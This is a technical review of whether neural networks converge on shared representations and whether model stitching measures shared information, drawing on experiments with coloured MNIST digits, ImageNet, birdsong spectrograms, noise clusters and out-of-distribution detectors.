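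Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had neighbours more similar to one another's. Huh and colleagues then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. The highest agreement score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours if each item has ten. With about a thousand items, chance would give 0.01, so the score is well above chance, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

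"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The first reason resembles the earlier proof that two representations must hold the same information if they are equally useful for every task. Real training covers many tasks but not all, so it narrows the range of possible representations without reducing it to one.

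Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world. They consider models that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. For a model of this kind, under mild conditions, the best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log \[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))\] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. With logarithms in base 2, if two things occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is 2. Since these probabilities belong to the events themselves, a model that sees the events and a model that reads about them will arrive at the same dot products, apart from the constant.

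The proof assumes that every observation corresponds one to one with an event, so a picture and a caption of the same event each preserve everything about it. The two therefore hold the same information, in Shannon's sense, before any model learns from them. The proof shows that two models will arrange shared information in the same way, but not that models with different information will come to share it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that when the inputs contain different information, the amount they share limits how far alignment can rise. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did align better with the pictures.

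### Tests of the hypothesis

Some of the geometric evidence for the hypothesis has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on common measures even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that wider networks can score higher by chance. If two networks each produce 1,024 independent random values for each of 1,024 inputs, linear CKA between them will be about 0.5. Values in real networks are correlated, which makes this effect smaller, but the effect still grows with width. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

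To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they took a score that chance would rarely exceed, τ, as the new zero. A raw score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

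Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, linear CKA correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. A further analysis indicated that the models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Tests with video models gave a similar pattern.

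Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it. They also consider their findings compatible with other follow-up work from 2025 and 2026, which examined the effects of model size, training time and data, and extended the comparison to video models and biological vision.

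Two systems can still share many neighbourhoods without encoding the same information. If most squares in a collection were red and most circles blue, a system that recorded only shape and one that recorded only colour would agree about many neighbours, though each would lack information that the other had. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, that measures of how representations vary together cannot settle what any of them represents, because a state that varies with two things might represent either or both. On this view, the hypothesis needs a further test of content, perhaps one based on how a system uses its representations in a task.

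*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations learned from different kinds of data align, but rejects Huh and colleagues' Platonic explanation as unmotivated. It argues that the events behind the data are not themselves a representation, so representations could not converge on them.

Even a successful defence of the hypothesis would not settle the hospital's problem, because a network trained only to detect pneumonia has a single purpose. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, and allow that a system built for a single purpose may rely on shortcuts "detached from reality".

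## Experiments that stitched networks relying on different cues

Bansal and colleagues assumed that networks with very different representations would fail to stitch. Smith and colleagues tested this by training networks that had to rely on different cues and then stitching them together. The stitched networks often did at least as well as the receiver alone.

### The coloured digits

The most carefully controlled experiments use MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Smith and colleagues gave each digit its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, and made four new datasets.

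| Dataset | Pictures | Correct label | What the network has to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Each digit on its own colour | The digit, which the colour also gives away | Shape, colour or both |
| Digit | Each digit on a random one of the ten colours | The digit | Shape |
| Colour | Each digit on a random one of the ten colours | The colour | Colour, though the network may also represent shape |
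| Colour-Only | A plain colour with no digit | The colour | Colour |

Each network is named after the dataset it was trained on, so the Colour network learned to classify background colours regardless of the digit. Each colour is labelled with the number of its paired digit, so "red" and "0" are the same answer, and all the networks have the same ten possible outputs.

The Correlated pictures represent ordinary data that contain a shortcut. A network trained on them could rely on shape or on colour, and its accuracy would not show which. Smith and colleagues could not control which cue a network learned from these pictures, so they used the other datasets to train networks whose cues they knew. The Colour network classified 100% of the Correlated test pictures correctly, and the Digit network 97.8%. The Colour-Only network, which was trained on pictures without digits, classified only 68.6%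 correctly.

### Colour senders in a shape receiver

Smith and colleagues made the Digit network the receiver, then trained and tested the stitches on Correlated pictures. All the networks were ResNet-18s, and the stitch was a 1×1 convolution, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Smith and colleagues tried five cuts, from before the first block of layers to just before the final linear layer. With Correlated, Digit and Colour senders, the stitched network was more accurate than the Digit network alone at every cut. Stitched networks with Colour-Only senders also beat it. At the earliest cut, the average accuracies on Correlated pictures were as follows:

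| Network | Alone | As sender, with Digit as receiver | As receiver, with Digit as sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Some of the improvement came from the stitch rather than the sender. The Digit network was trained on pictures with random backgrounds, and training a stitch on Correlated pictures let the combined network adapt to them. Even stitching the Digit network into itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%. The Colour sender reached 99.9%, which also exceeds this stricter baseline.

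Stitching the Colour and Digit networks also worked in the other direction, with Digit as the sender and Colour as the receiver. Accuracy at this cut was 100%, the same as for the Colour network alone. Almudévar and Ortega's requirement that stitching succeed in both directions would therefore not have distinguished these two networks.

A more restricted stitch did not distinguish the networks either. Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with a penalty on the size of the stitch's weights. Even the weakest of the three penalties they tried dominated the loss, yet a network that named colours still reached at least 99.9% accuracy at every cut when stitched into one that named digits. A penalty ten times as strong reduced accuracy to about 60% at one cut. However, it also reduced accuracy when they stitched the colour network into itself, and at four of the six cuts the colour network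 was more accurate in the digit network than in itself.

The result did not depend entirely on the architecture. Most stitches between networks built on VGG19, an older and larger design, matched or exceeded the receiver's accuracy. In a much smaller network, a colour-based sender reached only about 77% accuracy at the first two cuts, compared with the receiver's 88%, but 98% and 97% at the last two.

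Smith and colleagues also looked for signs that the receiver processed the senders' representations differently. They estimated the number of independent directions in which the values in the receiver's first layer varied after the stitch. For two of the five cuts, this number clearly differed between Digit and Correlated senders, although both were stitch-compatible. The researchers treat this as supporting evidence only, because two senders could produce the same number while supplying quite different information.

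### Whether shape leaked through

The Colour network learned from pictures that contained digits. Its layers may have passed on the digits' shapes even though its answers did not depend on them, just as the sentence-reading networks in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments retained tense. A stitch trained to produce the right answers could then have found the shape in the sender's representation and supplied it to the receiver. In that case, the receiver would have been using its usual cue, and the stitch would have succeeded because both representations contained the same information.

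Smith and colleagues' own measurements make this a serious possibility. They passed greyscale digits through untrained ResNet-18s and trained linear classifiers on the representations. The classifiers identified 97.9% of digits at the earliest cut and 82.9% at the last. If random layers preserve that much information about shape, layers trained to recognise colour may preserve much of it too. Using Colour-Only senders does not remove the problem, because the Correlated pictures used for the stitch contain digits.

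Leakage matters only if the claim is about what the representations contain. If "similar information" instead means that two networks rely on the same cues, the Correlated experiment already refutes the claim, because the Colour network relied on colour and the Digit network on shape, whatever else their layers carried. A hospital could not tell whether a new diagnostic network relied on metal tokens by learning that it could be stitched into one that did not.

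To rule out leaked shape information, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They took a Colour-Only sender and a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch on plain patches of colour. The receiver alone identified 99.0% of greyscale digits, and the stitched network labelled 100% of the colour patches correctly at every cut. Because no digit had entered the sender at any stage, it could not have passed digit shapes to the receiver.

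They also replaced the sender's representations with clusters of noise. For each of the ten classes, they chose a random list of numbers of the length the stitch expected (3,136 with the cut before the second block), then made 6,000 training examples by adding noise to it. A stitch connected these clusters to the Digit receiver with full compatibility. Results with VGG19 were less consistent. Digit receivers again did well, but some receivers trained on colour did badly, and repeated attempts with the worst of them gave accuracies between 40% and 80%.

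### A task the receiver never had

Removing the digits also meant that the stitched network had to sort colours, a task the greyscale receiver had never learned. Bansal and colleagues had measured how well a sender's layers worked in a receiver on the task the receiver had learned. A defender of stitching could say that Smith and colleagues trained the stitch to do a new task with parts of existing networks, rather than checking whether two networks can do their original task with each other's representations.

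Some of the control experiments support this objection. An untrained sender also achieved 100% accuracy on the colour patches at every cut. So did the greyscale network when Smith and colleagues stitched it into itself and trained the stitch on colours. The stitched network can therefore succeed even if the sender has learned nothing, so its success is not evidence of what the sender learned. Smith and colleagues think these controls strengthen their case. They view the stitch and receiver together as a fixed probe that can succeed whenever the classes are sufficiently separate in the sender's representation.

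They respond to the objection by saying they changed the task deliberately, because they could not otherwise rule out leakage. They also argue that the changed task shows that, in general, a stitch can succeed regardless of which patterns in the input produced the sender's representation.

The Correlated experiment keeps the usual task but allows leakage, and the colour-patch experiment excludes leakage only by changing the task, so neither alone proves that a sender with no shape information could succeed on the receiver's own task. A thought experiment comes close to proving it. A sender that recorded only the colour of a picture's corner, which the digits never reach, would represent a Correlated picture of a 3 and a plain patch of the same colour identically. If a stitched network with this sender labelled every plain patch correctly, it would also label every Correlated picture correctly.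 With the Digit network as receiver, it would then succeed on a task the receiver can do by shape, even though the sender provides no shape information.

The remaining gap is that the colour-patch experiment used the greyscale receiver rather than the Digit one. The noise experiment makes it very likely that the Digit receiver would work, since it worked with ten clusters unrelated to pictures. This shows that a leak-free pair can be stitch-compatible in the usual setting, but not how much the actual Colour sender's success depended on colour rather than on leaked shape.

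Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, each with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class. The sender did barely better than chance on unaltered photographs, so it relied heavily on the pixel. They trained the receiver on unaltered photographs, and it did about equally well with or without the pixel. When they trained a stitch on the altered photographs, the stitched network's outputs agreed closely with the receiver's at the later cuts. This happened with every standard method they tried for training the stitch, including direct matching.

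Leakage could still explain some of that agreement, but another experiment by Athanasiadis and colleagues limits how much. The sender had been trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10, both without the pixels. The researchers trained the stitch on CIFAR-10 photographs with the pixels added, so the classes were exactly those the receiver had been trained on. They then swapped the pixels between classes in the test photographs. Agreement with the receiver fell, especially when each class's pixel had always been in the same place. The stitched network was therefore performing the receiver's own task with a cue that the receiver did not use. The swap did not change the objects in the photographs, so leaked information about them cannot explain the fall.

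### The same network with the labels shifted

Smith and colleagues also cut a single network in two and stitched it back together with the labels moved up by one, so the stitch had to make the last layers output "8" for a picture of a 7, "9" for an 8, and "0" for a 9. They did this with networks trained on Correlated, Colour-Only and greyscale pictures. All three became stitch-compatible with themselves in this way, especially at later cuts, though the greyscale network always lost some accuracy at early cuts.

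Smith and colleagues reason that the network must represent a 7 differently from an 8 to tell them apart. Yet the stitch turns its representation of a 7 into one that its last layers classify as an 8. This is good evidence that a stitch can change which class a representation stands for. But the sender and receiver come from the same network, so this is not a case of compatible networks holding different information about the picture. Moving every label up by one is also a one-to-one relabelling, so it leaves the amount of Shannon information about the class unchanged.

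### Photographs, birdsong and two baselines

Colours and digits are easy to tell apart, so harder tasks might expose the difference between cues. Smith and colleagues reply that networks are known to favour simple rules and shortcuts, and that nobody has a procedure for deciding when a task is complex enough for stitching to be reliable. They still repeated the experiments with ResNet-50s trained on larger datasets. They treat these results as supporting evidence, because no one knows exactly which cues such networks use, and base their claims on the coloured digits.

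One pair consisted of a network trained on ImageNet and another trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version in which local texture no longer predicts the class. The ImageNet network tends to rely on texture, while the Stylized one has to rely more on shape. Another pair combined photographs with birdsong. Smith and colleagues converted bird recordings into spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time, and trained a network to sort them into ten classes. Finally, they connected 1,000 clusters of noise to the ImageNet network.

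When the sender and receiver have learned different tasks, "as good as the receiver alone" can mean matching the receiver's accuracy either on the data used for the stitch, which is normally the sender's task, or on the receiver's own task. The table gives the percentage of top-scoring answers that were right at six cuts, from the earliest to the last, followed by the two baselines.

| Sender and receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Receiver on sender's task | Receiver on own task |
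|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 7.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 6.6 | 78.0 |
| Noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None given | 76.1 |

Smith and colleagues use the higher baseline in each case. By that standard, the ImageNet network works in the Stylized one, and noise works in the ImageNet network, from the third cut onwards. The Stylized network does not work in the ImageNet network at any cut. Photographs work in the birdsong network only at the last cut, or at the last two if a right answer anywhere in the top five counts. With the lower baseline, every image-trained pair in the table is compatible at every cut.

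Neither baseline is satisfactory when the tasks differ. The birdsong network classifies only 6.6% of photographs correctly, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, so almost any stitch that learns something will beat it. The other comparison, 88.4% on photographs against 78.0% on birdsong, is between scores on two different tests, and the ten photograph classes may be easier to separate than the ten song classes.

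The Stylized sender's failure illustrates the same problem. Smith and colleagues think it probably failed because it was not very good at its own task. With its original last layers, the sender classified 56.2% of stylized pictures correctly, but the stitched network had to reach 76.1% to meet the higher baseline. At the last cut, the stitched network reached 49.2%, only 7 points below the sender's own score. The failure is therefore poor evidence that stitching detected a difference between shape and texture.

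Success at the last cut is also weak evidence about the receiver, because only one linear layer of the receiver follows the stitch, so the accuracy mostly reflects the sender. The ImageNet sender scored 74.3% at that cut, close to the 76.1% it scores with its own last layer.

In the birdsong experiment, the ImageNet network was the sender and the birdsong network was the receiver, although Smith and colleagues describe the direction inconsistently. One passage describes stitching a birdsong network to a pretrained ImageNet network, which suggests the reverse. Their introduction and results table both have ImageNet as the sender, and the reported accuracies fit this. The 78.0% listed as the receiver's accuracy on its own task is the birdsong network's accuracy on birdsong. When the receiver was tested on the sender's pictures without a stitch, the right answer was among its top five 50.4%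 of the time, about what guessing would give a receiver with ten possible answers.

### Clothes into digits

Smith and colleagues extended the argument to networks that produce pictures. An autoencoder's encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the picture from that list. The researchers trained one autoencoder on MNIST digits and another on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, then stitched the clothing encoder to the digit decoder.

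No digit is the right match for a coat, so the researchers had to make up training targets for the stitch. One method paired the classes, for instance bags with 0 and coats with 1, matched pictures at random within each pair, and trained the stitch to make the decoder produce the matching digit. The other ignored the classes. It matched the stitch's outputs one to one with the digit encoder's lists of numbers so that the total distance between them was as small as possible, then trained the stitch to reduce that distance.

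Both methods turned clothes into recognisable digits. The pictures were blurrier with the paired classes, probably because the random matching pushed the stitch's output towards an average digit. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10's photographs also worked with the digit decoder. Smith and colleagues judged these results by eye, and a decoder that has only produced digits may turn many inputs into something like a digit. The experiment shows that a stitch can convert one network's representations into a form another network's decoder can use, but it provides little evidence of how much detail survives.

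### Which versions of the claim fail

A defender could accept all these results and still hold, in Hernandez and colleagues' cautious wording, that representations with similar purposes encode similar information "in some sense". The Colour and Digit networks both encode which of ten classes a picture belongs to, and their information may be similar in that sense. Hernandez and colleagues considered a similar idea after finding that late layers of one network could be stitched into much earlier layers of another. As one possible explanation, they suggested that networks gradually discard everything except the class, which is all the stitch has to pass on.

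For Correlated pictures, this reply is correct. Every 3 has the same background colour and no other digit has it, so colour and digit class are the same information in Shannon's sense. With ten equally common classes, that information amounts to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. One can also limit how much the networks' representations could add to each other. According to a standard result called Fano's inequality, a network that chooses among ten classes with an error rate of e leaves at most

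h(e) + e log₂ 9

bits of uncertainty about the class, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For the Digit network, e is 0.022 and the limit is 0.22 bit. The Colour network's representation can therefore add no more than 0.22 bit about the class to the Digit network's. In the other direction the limit is close to zero, because the Colour network makes almost no mistakes.

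The reply is less convincing when no picture contains both cues. In the colour-patch experiment, red corresponds to 0 only because the experimenters gave both the same number. The shifted labels suggest that other pairings would have worked too. If an experimenter may pair the classes however she likes, any two networks that can each separate ten equally common groups "share" 3.3 bits, even if one sorts birdsong and the other photographs. Similar information in this sense would be useless to the hospital.

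Two networks can be stitched together even if they rely on different cues. Their representations also need not hold the same information about the whole input, since a cluster of noise identifies a class without describing any picture. Bansal and colleagues' results still support two limited conclusions. The receiver's last layers can get the class from the sender's representation through a simple map, and if both networks make almost no errors on the same pictures, the two representations hold nearly the same information about the class. Neither conclusion extends to a red picture of a 7.

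Smith and colleagues argue that if networks relying on different cues can sometimes be stitched together, stitching compatibility cannot identify equivalent information, even if other such pairs fail. They are right that a successful stitch doesn't guarantee equivalent information, but it could still be useful evidence if networks that perform well using different cues rarely stitched successfully. Experiments on deliberately chosen pairs cannot measure how often such networks succeed, though they show that one cannot assume success is rare.

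### Shared reality and quality

Some researchers explain successful alignment by proposing that networks converge on a shared model of reality. Smith and colleagues strongly reject this explanation for their own results. They find it hard to imagine what understanding of reality an ImageNet network, a birdsong network and clusters of random noise could share, and think it more plausible that stitching worked because the classes formed well-separated clusters. They allow that networks might be converging, and that converged networks might well be stitch-compatible. But they argue that compatibility cannot establish convergence, because networks that have not converged can also be compatible. This does little to weaken Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, rests mainly on geometric evidence.

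Smith and colleagues also doubt that stitching can measure which of two representations is better. Bansal and colleagues had counted a good sender's ability to improve a receiver as an advantage of the method. But the Colour-Only and Digit networks each improved the other. With Colour-Only as the sender, the Digit network's accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.9%, and with Digit as the sender, the Colour-Only network's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 98.5%. If such gains meant that the sender had the better representation, each network's representation would be better than the other's. Stitching the Digit network into itself also raised its accuracy by 1.7 points, which by the same reasoning would make its representation better than itself.

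These contradictions arise partly because neither receiver had learned from Correlated pictures, so both had room to improve once a stitch adapted them. Bansal and colleagues' receivers had less room because they had already learned the task on which the stitches were tested. A researcher could reduce the problem by comparing each sender with the receiver stitched into itself, instead of with the receiver alone. Smith and colleagues would still question what she learned from stitching. If a stitch fails because one network is less accurate than the other, she could have seen that in their accuracy scores. If it fails because the receiver doesn't separate the classes well at that layer, she could have measured the separation directly.

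## Why a stitch can succeed without reproducing the receiver's own representation

In Smith and colleagues' experiments, clusters of random noise could replace a sender because, once the classes are well separated, a stitch only has to move each class to a region that the receiver's last layers label correctly. That region need not be where the receiver's own first layers would have put the picture, and they may never put any picture there.

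### Moving the class centres

Suppose a sender represents every picture of a class by values close to one point, the class centre. There are two classes, with centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The receiver's last layers assign the point (3, 1) to the first class and (−1, 2) to the second. A suitable stitch is the matrix that has those two points as its columns. It turns any pair of values (u, v) into

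(3u − v, u + 2v),

so (1, 0) goes to (3, 1) and (0, 1) goes to (−1, 2). A picture slightly off its centre, at (0.9, 0.1), goes to (2.6, 1.1), which the receiver will probably still assign to the first class.

The same method works for any number of classes if the centres are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Let C be the matrix with the sender's centres as its columns, and T the matrix with the chosen points in the receiver's space as its columns. The stitch

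M = T(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

gives MC = T(CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀC = T, so every centre lands exactly on its chosen point. The inverse exists because the centres are independent. Ten centres can be independent only if the representation has at least ten values, but most layers have far more. Ten random lists of 3,136 numbers, as in one of the noise experiments, are practically certain to be independent.

The only information the formula uses about the pictures is their positions in the sender's representation. If all the red pictures form one cluster there, M can map that cluster to a point that a shape-based receiver labels "0", even if the sender doesn't encode shape. Swapping the columns of T swaps the labels, which is why a network could be stitched into itself with every label moved up by one.

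The chosen points can even be representations that the receiver itself produces. Suppose the experimenter picks one picture of a 3 and uses the receiver's representation of it as the target for every 3. The stitched network would then label every 3 correctly, and its last layers would receive only values that occur in normal use. But those values would describe the slant and thickness of the chosen 3, not of the 3 in the input picture.

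The stitch works better when the centres are far apart compared with the spread around them. If a picture's representation differs from its centre by e, the stitch maps it to the target plus Me. In the example above, an error of 0.05 in the second value hardly matters. But if the centres were (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the stitch would have to stretch a gap of 0.1 into the gap between (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and the same error towards the other centre would move a picture halfway to the wrong class's target.

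### When the stitch is a 1×1 convolution

The algebra is exact for an unrestricted linear map, but most of the experiments used 1×1 convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position. Suppose the sender's two values come from one channel at two positions, left and right, rather than from two channels. A 1×1 convolution can only multiply both values by the same weight w and add the same constant b. It turns (1, 0) into (w + b, b) and (0, 1) into (b, w + b). The first target, (3, 1), requires b = 1, while the second, (−1, 2), requires b = −1, so no 1×1 convolution can produce both. If the receiver next averages over positions, both classes give the same average and the receiver cannot separate them.

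The same restriction applies to realistic layers on a larger scale. At the cut before the second block of a ResNet-18, Smith and colleagues' representations had 64 channels on a 7×7 grid. Ten exact targets would fix 31,360 output values, but a 1×1 stitch has only 4,160 adjustable numbers, including its constants, so it will usually miss them. The stitch may still succeed, because the receiver assigns a whole region to each class and the stitch only has to reach that region. Clustering makes success likely in these layers but doesn't guarantee it.

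The guarantee returns at the last cut, because a ResNet has averaged over positions by then, and with only one position left a 1×1 convolution is an unrestricted linear map. In Smith and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 noise clusters and an ImageNet receiver, the stitch failed at the first two cuts and succeeded from the third onwards. This is roughly what one would expect from the algebra, since the grid shrinks and the channels multiply with depth in these networks, although Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have made the early cuts work. They offer a similar explanation for their uneven results with VGG19. At the early cut where some receivers did badly, each channel covered a 32×32 grid, about 21 times as many positions as in the ResNet-18. They also mention a rival explanation, that a ResNet's skip connections make it easier to stitch.

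### Blurring the clusters

Smith and colleagues tested the clustering explanation by spreading out the noise. They kept the cluster centres fixed, increased the radius from the 0.1 used in their main experiments, and trained new stitches into two ResNet-18s cut before the third block. One receiver had learned greyscale digits and the other plain colours.

| Receiver | Accuracy at radius 0.5 | At radius 0.9 | At radius 0.99 | At radius 1.0 | Receiver alone, on its own task |
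|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 98% |
| Colour | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 100% |

Accuracy fell as the clusters spread. With the digit receiver, the result changed from compatible to incompatible between radii of 0.5 and 0.9, though the noise was no more related to digits at one radius than at the other. They point out that one can tune the noise to make the stitching penalty positive, negative or zero.

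The fall is small, however. Clusters ten times as wide as the originals still gave 96%, probably because clusters in thousands of dimensions can overlap in every dimension and still be easy to separate. The test also covers only one cut in two networks, and any classifier does worse when classes overlap. It shows that separation is enough for a successful stitch and that losing it makes the stitch worse, but not how much of the success of stitches between real networks comes from separation alone.

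A second test supports the same conclusion. Smith and colleagues stitched ten, five and two noise clusters into the large receivers trained on ImageNet and its stylized version. Fewer clusters were easier to stitch, and with two clusters the ImageNet receiver reached 100% after one pass through the training data.

### Joining layers that are far apart

The first evidence of a problem with stitching came from layers that should not have matched. Bansal and colleagues had stitched only corresponding layers of networks with the same architecture. Hernandez and colleagues extended the method to layers of different shapes. They used four-stage ResNets with one or two blocks per stage, which gave 16 architectures with between 10 and 18 layers. Each network scored above 90% on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks, connecting every block of the sender to every block of the receiver.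 Where the layers' spatial grids differed in size, the stitch either merged neighbouring positions or copied each position several times before applying a 1×1 convolution.

In one set of stitching experiments, a sender layer worked well with every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier. A layer three-quarters of the way through one network could feed the part of another that normally starts a quarter of the way through, with accuracy near 90%. Accuracy was low when early layers fed into late ones. In a grid of accuracies, the successful pairs formed a triangle rather than the diagonal that had been expected, in which each layer works well with only one or two counterparts at a similar depth. Joining a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 produced the same triangle.

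In a control with untrained networks, accuracy was low almost everywhere, so the stitches were not solving the task by themselves. The exceptions were in the corners of the grid. For instance, an untrained sender cut very early changes the picture so little that a stitch can largely undo the changes.

Hernandez and colleagues proposed two explanations for the triangle. The first is that either networks keep most of a picture's detail through all their layers, or they lose it and the stitch needs only the class. The second, which they called the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitch produces something the receiver's own layers would not, perhaps an unrealistic combination of the most indicative features for each class, but the receiver's last layers still label it correctly.

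To test the hacking hypothesis, they trained a second set of stitches to reproduce the receiver's own representation, a method called direct matching. If task-loss matching produced something alien to the receiver, its output should be many orders of magnitude further from the receiver's representation than the output of direct matching. It was usually further away, but the difference varied widely. In four sets of results covering all pairs of layers, the average squared error was between 1.7 and about 1,000 times as large for task-loss matching as for direct matching. They had hoped for a larger and more consistent difference, and concluded that the test was inconclusive.

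Distance from the receiver's representation may have been the wrong thing to measure. A stitch's output could be far from that representation only in directions that the last layers ignore, which would be harmless, or close to it on average but wrong in the one direction that matters to those layers. Hernandez and colleagues also stitched later layers back into the first one to view the output as a picture, but the only pattern they saw was that detail faded with depth.

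### Representations outside the receiver's normal range

Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, examined the hacking hypothesis with a better method. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on pictures in the CIFAR-10 classes. Networks of the same architecture differed only in their random starting weights. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps a list of values for each. The ResNets have eight blocks and the transformers have twelve. Balogh and Jelasity stitched every block to every other, both between networks and within a single network.

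However similarity is defined, a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer in its network, and stitching within a network can test this. Between networks of the same design, a layer should be most similar to the layer at the same position in the other network. The table gives the share of layers for which each measure gave the correct match the highest similarity. Besides CKA, it includes a measure based on canonical correlations and one based on the best rotation from one representation to the other. Direct matching appears twice, judged once by how closely the stitch reproduces the receiver's representation and once by the accuracy of the stitched network.

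| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlations (weighted) | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Best rotation | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, judged by closeness | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
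| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Most of the perfect scores in the first two columns were guaranteed, since no representation can be closer to a layer than the layer itself. Only the two measures based on accuracy could have failed, and only task-loss matching did. It scored about three-quarters of the transformer layers as more similar to some other layer than to themselves.

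The margins behind this failure were often tiny. The next table shows some of Balogh and Jelasity's results from stitching a ResNet-18 to itself. Relative accuracy is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the original's. Many layers scored between 0.97 and 1.00 as senders into layer 1, so small chance differences in training could decide which ranked first. This makes the rankings less strange than they look, but a score near its maximum for almost every candidate is of little use for finding the right one.

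| Layer | Relative accuracy, this layer into layer 1 | Detector score, this layer into layer 1 | Relative accuracy, layer 1 into this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The detector score in the third column is the new instrument. For each layer of each receiver, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate network to recognise representations that are out of distribution, or unlike those the layer normally produces. The detector first learned to classify the receiver's ordinary representations. It then learned to separate them from the representations that the same layer produced for a large set of unrelated images. Its verdict depends on the energy,

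E = −log Σ exp(sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the detector's score for class j and the sum runs over all the classes. Energy is low when at least one class gets a high score, and training pushed it down for ordinary representations and up for unrelated ones.

The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen stitched representation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance at distinguishing them, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. When layer 8's output is stitched into the layers after layer 1, the network is as accurate as the original, but the detector scores every stitched representation as abnormal. Across both architectures, complete separation was common and usually came with high accuracy.

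Even a layer stitched into itself could drift. The stitch started out reproducing the layer perfectly, but after task-loss training the score at layer 6 was 0.89. The scores went the other way at layer 7, where representations from layer 8 got 0.10, so the detector usually rated them as more typical than the genuine ones. One possible reason is that layer 8 separates the classes more cleanly than layer 7 does, and a cleaner cluster gives the detector a higher score for one class.

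Differences in grid size could have caused the abnormal scores, because layers 1 and 2 of the ResNet have the same grid and the jump comes at layer 3. Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet with the same grid in every layer and got the same result. They also repeated the stitching with transformers trained on ImageNet, and five passes through the data were enough to make distant layers appear highly similar.

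These results support the hacking hypothesis much better than Hernandez and colleagues' distances did, but they don't show that abnormal representations hold different information. If a stitch reproduced the receiver's representation except for adding 100 to one value that the last layers ignore, a good detector would reject every example, even though no information had changed. A normal score doesn't prove that the information is the same either, since the stitch that sends every 3 to the representation of one particular 3 would produce nothing abnormal.

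### The case for direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead. In their experiments, a directly matched stitch gave high accuracy only when the detector classified its output as normal. Direct matching also never gave another layer a higher similarity score than the layer itself.

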